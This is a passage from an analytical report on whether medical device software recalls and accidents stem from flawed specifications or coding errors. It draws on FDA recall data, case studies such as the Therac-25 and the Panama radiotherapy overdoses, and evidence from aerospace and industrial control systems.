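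They note that this group contains exactly as many software-coded recalls as the full set, and conclude that their search missed no software-related devices. But the search included the root-cause field, so it was bound to match every record coded "software design". The comparison could not show whether the search missed recalls that firms blamed on an "algorithm" or an "app" and that the FDA coded as "device design".

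The search also returns irrelevant records, because a record matches if the product has "software" in its name, even if the fault was in a cable. Alemzadeh and colleagues discarded almost three quarters of their own keyword matches after reading them. The 1,405 "device design" records therefore can't be taken as 1,405 software faults.

But some of them are probably specification failures. When a program does what its developers specified and the patient still receives too much morphine, an investigator may reasonably conclude that the software worked and the device was badly designed. An investigator could also classify the case of the implanted pump with ambiguous hours and minutes fields as "use error", because a health professional entered the wrong interval. A coding error is less likely to be put in either category because it is more obviously a software problem.

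A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fifth of the 3,715 software-coded records, or 743, are specification failures. The "device design" and "use error" records in the broader group add up to 1,487. If half of those are also software specification failures, the total number doubles and the share becomes

(743 + 743) / (3,715 + 743) = 33%

Both fractions are made up. The codes put almost no limits on either of them.

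The FDA has examined the problems behind software recalls for at least one type of device. Linear accelerators, which deliver radiotherapy, had 176 recalls in fiscal years 2003 to 2012, more than any other device type, and software caused most of them. Over two thirds of these software recalls involved compatibility between treatment planning and delivery systems, user interfaces, or dose calculation. The FDA added that problems with radiology devices had mostly concerned clinical use rather than the technology itself.

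This suggests that many of the failures were specification failures, because compatibility and user interfaces both depend on assumptions about machines and users outside the program. But two systems can also fail to exchange data because a programmer made a mistake, and a wrong dose can come from a wrong formula or from a correct formula coded incorrectly. Radiotherapy may also depend more than most fields on separate systems working together.

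### Codes and the seriousness of recalls

Recalls coded "software design" and "device design" differ more in severity than in number. In GAO's tabulation of recalls that began in 2008 and 2009, one of the 181 "software design" recalls was in Class I, compared with 12 of the 201 "device design" recalls. FDA officials told GAO that they did not think root cause and recall class were related, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

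Recall class is a rough guide to actual harm. When FDA compared Class I recalls with a matched sample from Class II, it found associated deaths in 25% of the Class I recalls and 1% of the Class II recalls. If specification failures tend to receive the "device design" code, a study that counts only software codes could miss many of the most dangerous failures. GAO's table can't show whether this happens, because "device design" also includes purely mechanical faults.

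Other counts also show few software recalls in the highest risk class. Ronquillo and Zuckerman (2017) used FDA databases to find 627 devices that firms recalled from 2011 to 2015 primarily because of software defects. Only 12 of these devices (1.9%) had recalls in the highest risk class, but they accounted for 190,596 of the 1.4 million recalled units, or about 14%. Neither percentage distinguishes specification failures from coding errors.

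### Changes after release

In an older analysis, the FDA traced 79% of software recalls from 1992 to 1998 (192 of 242) to changes made after release. The modern codes seem to conflict sharply with that finding. In Chen and colleagues' data, the two codes that mention software changes, "software design change" and "software change control", account for about 8% of the software-coded records (283 of 3,715).

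Firms may have become better at changing software. The FDA's quality regulation took effect in June 1997, near the end of the older period, and the agency applied the regulation's validation requirements to every change to existing device software. Firms that followed the rules should have caught more of the defects their updates introduced.

This is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The older analysis found about 27 recalls a year from software changes and 7 from other software defects. In fiscal years 2008 to 2012, FDA assigned "software change control" to about 10 recalls a year and other software codes to about 139. If the codes accurately showed when defects arose, recalls from changes would have fallen by almost two thirds while other software recalls rose twentyfold. Growth in the use of software and better reporting could explain a large rise, but they should have increased both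 kinds of recall.

A change in how recalls are classified better explains the difference between the older and modern figures. For the older figure, the FDA attributed each defect to either the original software or a later change. Under the modern codes, staff choose the single best label from a long list, even when more than one is accurate. For example, if an update introduces a bad dosing rule, "software design" and "software design change" both apply.

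Wallace and Kuhn's study supports this explanation, because it covers recalls from 1983 to 1997, which overlap with the FDA's older period. They put only 6% of classifiable faults under "change impact", or 10% if their classes for quality assurance and configuration management are included. Improvements in practice can't account for so large a difference between two studies of software recalls from partly the same years.

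The list of codes has also changed. The FDA's tables for fiscal years 2008 to 2012 have three software codes, none of which is "software design change". Staff then would have had to put a bad design change under "software change control", "software design" or something else. The 157 records with the newer code probably come mostly from later recalls, so a total for the whole period understates how often that code would apply.

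Trends in these codes need similar care. *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic*, an article in the trade publication MD+DI, reports that recalls coded "software change control" rose 214% between 2010 and 2015. But almost any later year would look like a surge compared with 2010. The FDA's table has only 4 such recalls in fiscal year 2010, and software recalls overall were unusually low that year, at 80, compared with 121 the year before and 203 the year after.

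The true share of software recalls caused by changes could therefore still be close to 79%, or it could be much lower. Finding out would require checking whether the defect behind each recall was already in the first version the firm sold. The answer would help firms decide how much to retest after an update.

### What a software patch reveals

The way a firm fixes a device may be no better evidence than a cause code, because most software recalls lead to the same kind of fix. In 80% of the 778 software recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues identified, the fix was a new version or a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Software-related medical device recalls raise security, privacy concerns* describes a similar result from another study, in which 428 of 523 software recalls from 2002 to 2010 (82%) mentioned a software upgrade.

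A patch shows only that changing the program was a practical way to fix the device. The makers of the morphine pump could issue a patch for either the missing daily limit or the battery fault.

Firms sometimes use software to make up for faults elsewhere in a device. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that firms had addressed 8 of 179 hardware recalls with a software update. If a pump's motor runs slightly fast, for instance, changing the program that controls it may be cheaper than replacing every motor.

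In 130 of the 778 software recalls (17%), the firm only sent customers a notice or instructions, without changing the software. One firm whose software had a problem printing electrocardiograms told customers to print from a particular screen, or to wait until someone had confirmed the recording. Such a workaround asks users to avoid the conditions in which the program fails, and it can work for both wrong requirements and faulty code.

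Knowing which documents changed along with the code would be more informative, but the public recall record has no field for this. The specification was probably at fault if the firm rewrote its requirements before it wrote the patch, while the implementation was probably at fault if the firm corrected the program to match the existing requirements.

Alemzadeh and colleagues came close to drawing this distinction. They concluded that many recalled devices had been built without anyone identifying and handling the safety issues, or had safety mechanisms that developers had designed or implemented incorrectly. The first group would be specification failures and the second could include both specification failures and faulty code, but they did not count the recalls in each group.

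### Assigning codes automatically

Reading thousands of recalls by hand takes a long time, so Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026), in *RecallRisk-BERT*, tested whether trained programs could classify them instead. They used 54,165 product-level records from November 2002 to October 2025. The programs predicted each recall's class and the category of its cause from the firm's stated reason, the product description and some information about the type of device.

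They merged the FDA's 43 cause labels into nine categories and put "software design" under Design, together with causes related to packaging and labelling design. The separate Software category contains only the remaining software causes, which make up 0.7% of the records. That figure greatly understates software's share of recalls, given that 9% of Chen and colleagues' records have a software code.

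Their measure of success is called macro-F1. Suppose that 100 records belong to a category and that the program assigns 80 records to it, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, P, is 60/80 = 0.75, and the share of the category that it found, R, is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.67

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all nine categories, so the tiny Software category counts as much as Design, which has 27% of the records. A perfect program would score 1, and one that assigned every record to Unknown, the largest category at 29% of the records, would score about 0.05.

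Atalay and Yigit-Sert first trained their programs on a random 80% of the records and tested them on the other 20%. They then repeated the test in chronological order, by training on recalls that began before May 2021 and testing on later ones. The scores for predicting the cause were much lower the second time:

| Program | Random split | Later records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM, which combines many decision trees | 0.80 | 0.18 |
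| PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, predicting only the cause | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| RecallRisk-BERT, which adapts PubMedBERT to predict class and cause together | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Atalay and Yigit-Sert suggest two possible reasons for the drop. One is that the random split may have put records from the same recall on both sides. If a recall has three product records and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The program could then do well by recognising a recall it had already seen, without having learned much about causes. The other possible reason is that the mix of records changed over time. Provisional codes might contribute to this, since a recall from 2025 is more likely than one from 2010 to still be under investigation.

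The later test is a better guide to how such a program would do on new recalls, and 0.29 is too low for assigning codes without a person checking them. On the random split, RecallRisk-BERT misclassified 29 of the 70 Software records and put 15 of those 29 under Design. This confusion is not surprising, because the categories separate "software design" from other software problems.

A more capable language model would probably do better on later records. But these programs are trained to reproduce the FDA's codes, so a perfect score would mean only that the program's codes matched the FDA's. Such a program would still put both the missing daily limit and the lost dose count under Design, as the merged categories do.

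A program to separate the two kinds of failure would need training examples that experts had already classified as specification failures, implementation failures or indeterminate. Researchers would have to keep all the records from one recall together in either the training set or the test set, and test the program on later recalls. The program could then save a lot of reading, even if it classified many records as indeterminate.

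## Investigations of individual accidents and recalls

Investigators of a single accident can learn far more than a cause code contains, because they can run the machine again, read its manual and question the staff who used it. For a handful of accidents, they have published enough detail to apply the two-link test and to show who was hurt. But most of these accidents had several causes, and nobody chose them to be representative.

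### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Its X-ray mode needed a beam roughly 100 times as strong as its electron mode did, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the beam came on at full strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous overdose.

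*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Only eleven Therac-25 machines were installed. The hospital physicist estimated that the first patient, who lost a breast and the use of her arm, received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200 rads.

Two coding errors were eventually found. The software ran several tasks at once, and they passed information through shared variables with nothing to stop one task from reading a value while another was changing it. This is called a race condition because the outcome depends on which task reaches the variable first. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and then changed the entry to electrons. If an operator made this correction quickly, part of the program missed it, leaving the machine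 with a dangerous mixture of settings for the two modes.

The second error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter with a maximum of 255 rolled over to zero, and the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. The operator happened to start the treatment at such a moment, while the turntable was still in the position for using an ordinary light to line up the patient. Lecture slides from UT Austin label the Texas error a race condition and the Washington error an overflow combined with a race condition.

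Nobody would have specified either behaviour, so the code was clearly faulty in these accidents, even though there was no proper specification to compare it with. The evidence for the three earlier overdoses is weaker. Nobody investigated the first one carefully, and the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the second.

Coding errors only partly explain the accidents. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error that caused the Tyler overdoses, but its independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam, and it injured no one. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. In March 1983, after the commercial version was already available, AECL carried out a safety analysis but excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the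 computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that are still in use.

The missing interlocks are hard to classify. Strictly speaking, they did not break the second link, because a program that met its specification would have checked the turntable and protected the patient. The two-link test has no category for a design that becomes lethal when the code has an error. Most engineers would still call their absence a cause, since interlocks would probably have prevented the deaths at Tyler.

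The Therac-25 also had what looks like an ordinary specification failure. After certain faults it paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times. In Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused and displayed "no dose", so the operator kept resuming treatment until the machine no longer allowed it. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL had designed the machine to allow these retries, presumably assuming that a pause did not indicate danger to the patient. Operators had come to believe the same because pauses were common and almost always harmless. When the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, the company instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

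In the recall that followed the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch that sensed the turntable's position, and the FDA put the recall in Class II. AECL told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause, yet claimed that its changes had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. Leveson and Turner think software was probably responsible. The recall record would therefore have misled a researcher into coding the recall as a hardware fault with only a remote chance of serious harm.

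Even for the Therac-25, information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete because there was never an official investigation (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

### Radiotherapy planning in Panama

In August 2000, physicists at Panama's National Oncology Institute changed how they entered data into a treatment planning program, which calculates how long to leave a radiotherapy beam on. Over the next seven months, 28 patients received overdoses, many of them about twice the prescribed dose. Twenty-three of the patients had died by September 2005. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) attributes at least 18 of these deaths to radiation.

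A team of experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes how the accident happened in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). Doctors place blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. The program accepted at most four blocks when calculating the dose distribution, and one oncologist wanted five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. Then they found that they could enter all the blocks as if they were one, by tracing one loop around the inner edges and another around the outer edges.

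If they traced the loops in opposite directions, the treatment time was essentially correct. If they traced both in the same direction, it was about twice as long as it should have been. The calculation is, in simplified form:

treatment time = prescribed dose / dose rate at the tumour

Suppose the doctor prescribes 2 grays (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation) and the beam delivers 1 gray a minute at the tumour. The correct treatment time is 2 minutes. With both loops in the same direction, the program calculated about half the true dose rate at a depth of 10 cm, so it would give a time of about 4 minutes and the patient would receive about 4 grays.

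The program displayed no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked the same either way. The IAEA team produced the same error with one small block in a corner, so the error did not depend on having more than four blocks.

The mechanism in this case is about as certain as it could be, but we cannot tell whether the requirements or the code were at fault, because the published accounts quote the user manual and not the software's specification. The manual allowed up to four blocks and gave no instructions for tracing them. According to a different section, it made no difference whether an outline went clockwise or anticlockwise. If that applied to each loop separately, the program did not behave as its manual described. But it may have applied only to the outline as a whole, in which case the manual did not specify what should happen when two loops run in opposite directions.

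If the specification required a correct answer for every outline that the program accepted, or required the program to reject outlines like these, then the code violated it and this was an implementation failure. But the specification may have covered only simple outlines, because its writers assumed that users would enter one block at a time. In that case the programmers could have followed it exactly, and the mistake was the writers' assumption.

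Several checks might have caught the overdoses. The manual told users to verify results independently, but the physicists did not recalculate the treatment times by hand. In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review those patients' treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they assumed the computer's calculations were correct. Auditors tested the planning system in February 2001, but nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks. They tried several simple arrangements, including one with a single block, and measured doses within 2.1% of the prescription.

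Official bodies also attributed the accident to different causes. In an advisory, IAEA (2001) stated that the radiotherapy equipment had worked properly and that the cause was data entry. In its full report, the team also listed software features that made the mistake easy. Borrás reports that the FDA issued an injunction in 2003 to stop the program's maker, Multidata, from manufacturing and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States. In 2004 two of the physicists received four-year prison sentences in Panama, which they appealed. Someone choosing a single cause code for this accident could defend "use error" or "software design", but neither would show which step failed.

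### Three infusion pumps

The accounts of Fu's three infusion pump cases are much shorter, but two of them are easier to classify.

The buffer overflow is the clearest coding error. How far the shutdown caused the patient's brain death is less certain, because the source is an adverse event report. The specification may also have contributed. Stopping can be dangerous for a patient who depends on a continuous drug supply, although it is a sensible response to many faults. Fu does not mention whether the pump sounded an alarm or what it should have done after a crash.

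The implanted pump with the confusing hours and minutes fields is the clearest specification failure. The pump delivered the drug at the interval that the health professional entered. The patient passed out while driving, crashed, and later died after the family withdrew life support. A small doubt remains because the specification might have called for clear labels that a programmer then left out. The manufacturer recalled the software because of the ambiguous labels, and Fu cites that recall and an adverse event report of the death. A published cause can rarely be connected with a particular death in this way.

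It is unclear whether wrong requirements or faulty code caused the pump to read 20 mL as 200 mL, because Fu's table does not identify the pump or what its developers had specified. The table mentions patients "injured or killed" by overdoses but does not give their number.

### An app that drained an insulin pump

On 12 February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that works with its insulin pump. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), the app could crash, and the phone's operating system would then automatically restart it. With repeated crashes and restarts, the app communicated with the pump over Bluetooth so often that it could drain the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than the user expected and stop delivering insulin. The Class I recall covered 85,863 devices.

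The crash was very probably an implementation failure, since no one specifies that an app should crash. But a crash in a phone app does not have to stop an insulin pump. The phone behaved normally when it restarted the app, and the pump may have behaved as specified when it kept communicating. If the pump's developers had assumed that the app would connect only occasionally, they might have seen no need to limit Bluetooth's power use, which would be a specification failure in the pump. The recall notice does not contain enough information to tell whether this happened. Tandem's first corrected version, 2.7.1, did not solve the problem for everyone, and the company released version 2.8.2 in August.

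The number of injuries reported depends on the date of the count and the definition of an injury. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall* reports that Tandem knew of one injury requiring medical intervention when it wrote to users in late March. The FDA's notice lists 224 injuries reported by 15 April. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, which it defined as confirmed high blood sugar or an event requiring medical intervention. Two of the patients had gone to hospital, and no one had died.

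These figures allow a rough calculation:

224 / 85,863 = 0.26%, or about one reported injury for every 383 devices

107 / 85,863 = 0.12%

2 / 85,863 = 0.002%

This comes closer to a rate of harm than most case reports do, but people may have used the faulty version for very different lengths of time. The recall letter probably prompted some people to report injuries they would otherwise have ignored, while others may never have connected their high blood sugar with the app. Even an exact figure would apply to only one fault.

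### Class I recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recent recall notices often describe the symptom well but the cause poorly. In 2025, Dexcom corrected phone apps for its continuous glucose monitors, which track blood sugar with a sensor worn on the body. When a sensor's transmitter failed and sent the app an error message, the app was supposed to display a "Sensor Failed" alert. Instead, according to FDA (2025), the app ended the session and stopped reporting glucose values without alerting the user. A sleeping user could miss a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

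In its message to users, Dexcom (2025) called this fault a "bug". FDA's public notice, *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction*, calls it a "software design error", and the recall database has the code "software design". The most useful clue is the database entry's description of the missing alert as "expected", which suggests that the specification called for an alert and the code failed to produce it. But "expected" might mean only that any reasonable user would want an alert. An implementation failure seems more likely (moderate confidence). According to Dexcom's message, the fault was present in version 1.4 of its ONE+ app and in all earlier versions, so a late update did not introduce it.

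Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix infusion pump was recalled in February 2026. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) reports that the company found two anomalies in the pump's software. One is that pumps running on battery power for a long time may display the remaining charge inaccurately. The other appears to be the problem described in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps*, in which entering a rate with two leading zeros can freeze the interface.

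The freeze is probably a coding error, although the developers may have forgotten to specify what should happen with such an entry. The battery display problem could easily be either kind of failure. The program might miscalculate the charge, or it might correctly apply a formula that does not fit how real batteries run down. The recall could therefore contain one failure of each kind. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall* links the anomalies to two serious injuries but does not attribute either injury to a particular anomaly, so the harm could not be divided between them even if the cause of each anomaly were clear.

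Olympus's January 2026 recall of insufflation units, which inflate the abdomen with gas for keyhole surgery, is harder still to classify. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that a software algorithm could cause excessive pressure, which can lead to air embolism, cardiac arrest or death, and that Olympus had reported two serious injuries and no deaths by the end of 2025. The FDA's entry for one model, *Class 1 Device Recall Olympus High Flow Insufflation Unit* (2026), lists the manufacturer's reason as "Issue with software algorithm which may lead to overpressure events". The developers may have chosen a pressure limit that was too high, or the program may have failed to enforce a safe one.

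There will be no patch to examine either. FDA (2026) says Olympus discontinued these models and has not repaired them for many years, so hospitals have to stop using them.

### Fu's claim about early problems

Fu supports his claim that problems are "often set in place before any implementation begins" with a table of six cases, one for each stage of engineering. Half of the cases (requirements, design and human factors) involve work that can come before coding, but that share follows from his choice of one case per stage.

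The individual rows support the claim less than their labels suggest. Fu's example of a requirements failure is the Therac-25, but Leveson and Turner, who believed that most computer-related accidents stem from requirements, considered it unusual because it did involve coding errors. The human factors row is the key-bounce pump, which could be a failure of either requirements or code.

The design row concerns pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that someone could wirelessly trick into inducing a fatal heart rhythm. It is a good example of a dangerous specification, but Fu does not mention any patient who was harmed. He also points out that no public specification required home monitors for implanted heart devices to be physically incapable of reprogramming the implant. Malicious software on a monitor could therefore switch off a patient's therapy without violating the public specification.

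The later rows are also hard to assign to a single stage. Fu's example for testing is a London ambulance dispatch system that lost emergency calls. Poor testing can let a fault through, but the fault must already be in the specification or the code. For maintenance, he describes an antivirus update that mistook part of Windows for malware and made hospital computers restart repeatedly, including 2,500 of the 6,000 at one hospital. The antivirus company made the error, but anyone who had built clinical software on Windows had relied on an assumption about the world that failed.

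Two rows, the Therac-25 and the buffer overflow, clearly involve coding errors in devices that harmed patients. No row clearly shows a specification failure harming a patient on its own. The implanted pump, which Fu discusses outside the table, is the best example for his claim.

The cases do support a weaker version of the claim. In several of these accidents, a decision made before coding could have prevented the harm even though the code was also wrong. AECL could have kept the interlocks, and Tandem could perhaps have limited the power that Bluetooth used. But this would be true of nearly any accident, because a specification can almost always include more protection against coding errors. The weaker version is a good argument for hazard analysis, but it is little help in estimating how often the specification itself is at fault.

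### Counting accidents with several causes

Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Anyone calculating a share of failures still has to decide how to count accidents with more than one cause. The table applies each half of the two-link test separately to the nine cases.

| Case | Did the program depart from its specification? | Was the specification inadequate? | Deaths |
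| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therac-25 | Yes | Yes, in allowing retries | At least 2 |
| Panama planning program | Unclear | Unclear | At least 18 |
| Pump with buffer overflow | Yes | Unclear | 1 |
| Implanted pump | Probably not | Yes | 1 |
| Pump with key bounce | Unclear | Unclear | No figure |
| Tandem app and pump | Very probably | Unclear | None reported |
| Dexcom apps | Probably | Unclear | No figure |
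| Ivenix pump | Probably, for the freeze | Unclear | No figure |
| Olympus insufflation units | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |

Counting only the fault that set off each accident or recall gives five implementation failures, one specification failure and three cases that could be either, so specification failures make up between one and four of the nine. Counting every case in which the specification contributed gives at least two of the nine, and possibly all of them. Neither rule is wrong, but it is very hard to compare studies without knowing which rule each one used.

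The uncertainty is even greater for deaths. The table has at least 22, of which 18 are from Panama. Under the first rule, if Panama was an implementation failure, specification failures account for

1 / 22 = 5% of the deaths

and if Panama was a specification failure, they account for

(1 + 18) / 22 = 86%

This treats the minimum figures as exact. The answer depends almost entirely on one accident that nobody can classify from the published evidence. With a larger collection of cases, the answer would depend less on any one of them, but the problem would remain if a few accidents caused most of the deaths.

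### Which accidents become known

These nine cases could not provide a rate even if each classification were certain, because most serious failures never receive an investigation like the one in Panama. Leveson and Turner cite a finding from the 1980s that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring hospitals to report such events, but underreporting continued. Fu found only 372 adverse event reports that cited computer software issues, although well over 500 entries in the recall database from the same period listed software as a reason.

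Selection could also favour one kind of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that coding errors and specification failures each cause 100 serious accidents. Investigators publish detailed accounts of 10 accidents caused by coding errors, because a crash or a frozen screen is obviously a malfunction, but only 2 caused by specification failures, because hospitals blame the rest on staff. Coding errors would then make up 10 of the 12 published cases, or 83%, although they caused only half the accidents. The bias could also run the other way. For example, a race condition that depends on an operator's typing speed is difficult to reproduce, and AECL repeatedly told hospitals that its machine could not have caused an overdose.

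Recalls have their own selection effects, and a list of Class I recalls would give equal weight to recalls of very different sizes. MedTech Dive reports that only 333 people had downloaded a faulty version of the app for another Dexcom monitor, the G6, before the company caught the problem. That recall and Tandem's were both Class I, but Tandem's covered more than 250 times as many devices.

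## Evidence from other industries and the dispute over requirements

Investigators of spacecraft losses and factory accidents can often see much more of a system's design than a recall notice reveals. Many of them believe that dangerous software failures usually begin with wrong requirements and that few come from coding errors. If this is also true of medical devices, Wallace and Kuhn's figure of 4% for requirements errors is far too low. But the evidence does not fully support the claim, and the best-known figures do not measure the same thing.

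### Software that worked as intended

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has made the strongest version of the claim. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she writes that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and other industries, have been related to flawed requirements and misunderstandings about what the software should do.

Her argument starts from the fact that software doesn't wear out the way a corroding valve does, so any error in a program is a design error. Software also lets engineers connect so many components that nobody can anticipate all their interactions, and an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Backup computers offer little protection if they run the same program. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected value, and both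 shut down as designed.

The probable cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 fits her argument. The lander's software was supposed to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. NASA required the software to guard against premature touchdown signals, but the software requirements did not describe this one, so the designers did not allow for it. The software probably treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines at 40 metres. Under the two-link test, the requirement was right but the specification was too weak to guarantee it.

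The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes an even clearer case. A US soldier in Afghanistan had set the coordinates for an air strike on a GPS receiver when he noticed the low-battery light. He changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The receiver apparently followed its specification, unlike the morphine pump that lost its dose count during a battery change.

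Leveson's evidence is more mixed than her conclusion. She studied five spacecraft accidents and attributes two of them, Mars Polar Lander and Ariane 5, to errors in specification and design. In a third, a Titan rocket left a satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a file and nobody had tested the file used in flight, which is hard to call a wrong requirement. In the fourth, controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory after a series of mistakes in changing ground software and operating the spacecraft. The fifth, Mars Climate Orbiter, involved a mix-up of units whose origin people still dispute. Leveson found poor specification practices in all five accident reports, but a poor practice can be present without having caused the accident. She also complains that several of the investigations never looked closely at how the software was developed.

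NASA (2013) describes a review of spacecraft software in which most of 130 root causes came from inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors. This supports Leveson's view that problems usually start before coding. But the review groups requirements with design, and detailed design is part of implementation under Jackson's boundary. The share of specification failures could therefore be much smaller.

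### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

The hard data that Leveson cites come from *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993), which examined 387 software errors that engineers had found during the integration and system testing of two spacecraft. The engineers recorded 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. These 209 errors were 54% of the total.

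Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that led to it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely. Wallace and Kuhn mostly had to stop at identifying the fault.

She found four types of fault. In about half of the safety-related errors, the software had the right function but performed it incorrectly. In others it lacked an operation, often a check that its input was reasonable. The third type was a wrong value in a condition or limit, and 73% of these faults were safety-related. All three types occurred mainly because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. The fourth type, faults in the interface with other parts of the system, came mostly from poor communication between teams, such as software developers and systems engineers.

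Wallace and Kuhn list "improper limits" as a logic fault. A researcher who saw only a wrong limit in the program might blame the programmer, but Lutz could often trace such errors to a misunderstood requirement. Some of Wallace and Kuhn's logic faults may have had the same origin.

A misunderstood requirement is not always a specification failure, because the developer may have misread a correct document. Lutz's clearest specification failures are the missing requirements, which were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from failing to recognise requirements. The rest of those errors could include both specification failures and misreadings.

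In the same two projects, she found that safety-related errors came more often from inadequate requirements, while other errors came more often from the design phase. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that specification failures are more dangerous than other software errors.

But the harm was only potential, since engineers caught the errors before launch. Developers usually test individual modules before integrating them, so many simple coding errors had probably been fixed before Lutz's sample began. That would raise the share of requirements errors in the sample, but it would not obviously explain why the safety-related errors differed from the rest.

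### The 34 control-system incidents

The 44% figure comes from *Out of control* (2003), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, examines incidents where industrial control systems failed. The analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995, so the equipment it covers is more than thirty years old.

FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents as percentages. The last column converts these percentages to numbers of incidents.

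| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

With only 34 incidents, the true share for specification could easily have been anywhere from 29% to 61% (a 95% confidence interval), even if the incidents had been selected at random. They probably were not, since according to an HSE paper on an early group of the reports, those reports concerned incidents that came to inspectors' attention.

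In *Computers in Chemical Plant*, Jones listed two causes where HSE's later analysis has one. Poor specification of what the system should do accounted for more than 10% of the causes. "Poor safety integrity", typically shown by a lack of backups and safety devices, accounted for more than 30%. The two add up to more than 40%, so HSE appears to have merged them later under "specification".

If so, about three quarters of the 44% concerns missing protection. The interlocks that AECL left out of the Therac-25 would count here. The share of incidents in which the system's intended function was wrong would be only about

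44% × 10 / (10 + 30) = 11%

This is a rough figure, because Jones gives only lower limits and his reports may not be the same as the 34 incidents.

### Johnson and Holloway's objections

Johnson and Holloway argued in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software* (2006) that people blame requirements too readily. They accept that bad requirements contribute to accidents, but argue that requirements errors are hard to separate from later mistakes and that the statistics make this look easier than it is.

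They illustrate this with a Boeing 717 that lost power in one engine shortly after taking off from Launceston, Australia, in 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two channels, so that either could take over if the other failed. The first channel shut down because some unused memory had changed from 1s to 0s and failed a check for corrupted data. The second had cracked solder joints. With both channels out of action, the controller cut power to the fuel valve, and a spring closed it. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

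The manufacturer later changed the software to fill the unused memory with 0s. The original choice of 1s could count as a requirements failure, because the developers had misjudged what would happen to the memory in service. It could also count as a detailed design error, or as a failure to test the design against an earlier requirement to withstand corrupted memory. Under Jackson's boundary it would probably be an implementation failure, since the contents of unused memory are private to the machine. None of these labels covers the solder joints, which failed in a similar way when the same aircraft's other engine lost power about three weeks later. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack, so the backup channel had the same weakness as the main one.

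Johnson and Holloway's second objection is that, in hindsight, people can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented an accident. They then reason that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so someone must have failed to capture the requirement. By this reasoning, even the morphine pump's battery fault, a plain implementation failure, counts as a requirements failure, because nobody wrote "keep the dose count when the battery is changed".

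*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* helps show how much hindsight could matter. Prokop and two NASA teams reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, 90% of them in aerospace. Adding code could have averted 40% of the incidents, while only 16% involved traditional programming errors. Prokop concedes that one might equate missing code with missing requirements, but she thinks real requirements are rarely detailed enough to prevent many of these errors. For example, F-22 fighters had a software failure when they first crossed the international date line in 2007. She asks whether a requirement should have covered the date line or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

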